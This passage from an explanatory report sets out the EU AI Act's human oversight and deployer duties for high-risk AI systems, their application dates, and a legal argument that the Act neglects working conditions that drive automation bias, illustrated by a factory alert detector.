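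As at Sophos, a random sample has to be large, because only one of the factory's roughly 9,800 unflagged readings per shift comes from a fault. Readings just below the threshold should come from faults more often, but sampling only those will not give the overall miss rate.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will legally require some of these practices, but its human oversight rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply as of December 2026 because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that assess people's eligibility for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices.

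Systems in use before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Factory systems used only for quality control unrelated to safety do not count as safety components, so the rules probably would not cover a camera used to detect scratches on kitchen hoods, unless its failure could endanger someone.

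The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it safely. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses.

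The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system and tell workers before using it in their workplace. If the system may present a serious enough risk, the organisation must suspend it and notify the authorities. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short to judge whether some alerts were rightly dismissed, since the Allegheny score predicts what will happen to a child over two years.

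Neither article limits the number of alerts or sets a minimum time for checking one. The factory supervisor could have the right training and full authority to override the detector and still have only 2.3 minutes to check each alert. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough staff, but the article does not define the term.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on developers and does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of over-reliance. In the experiments, students given a third task began accepting alarms without checking them, which supports the point about working conditions.
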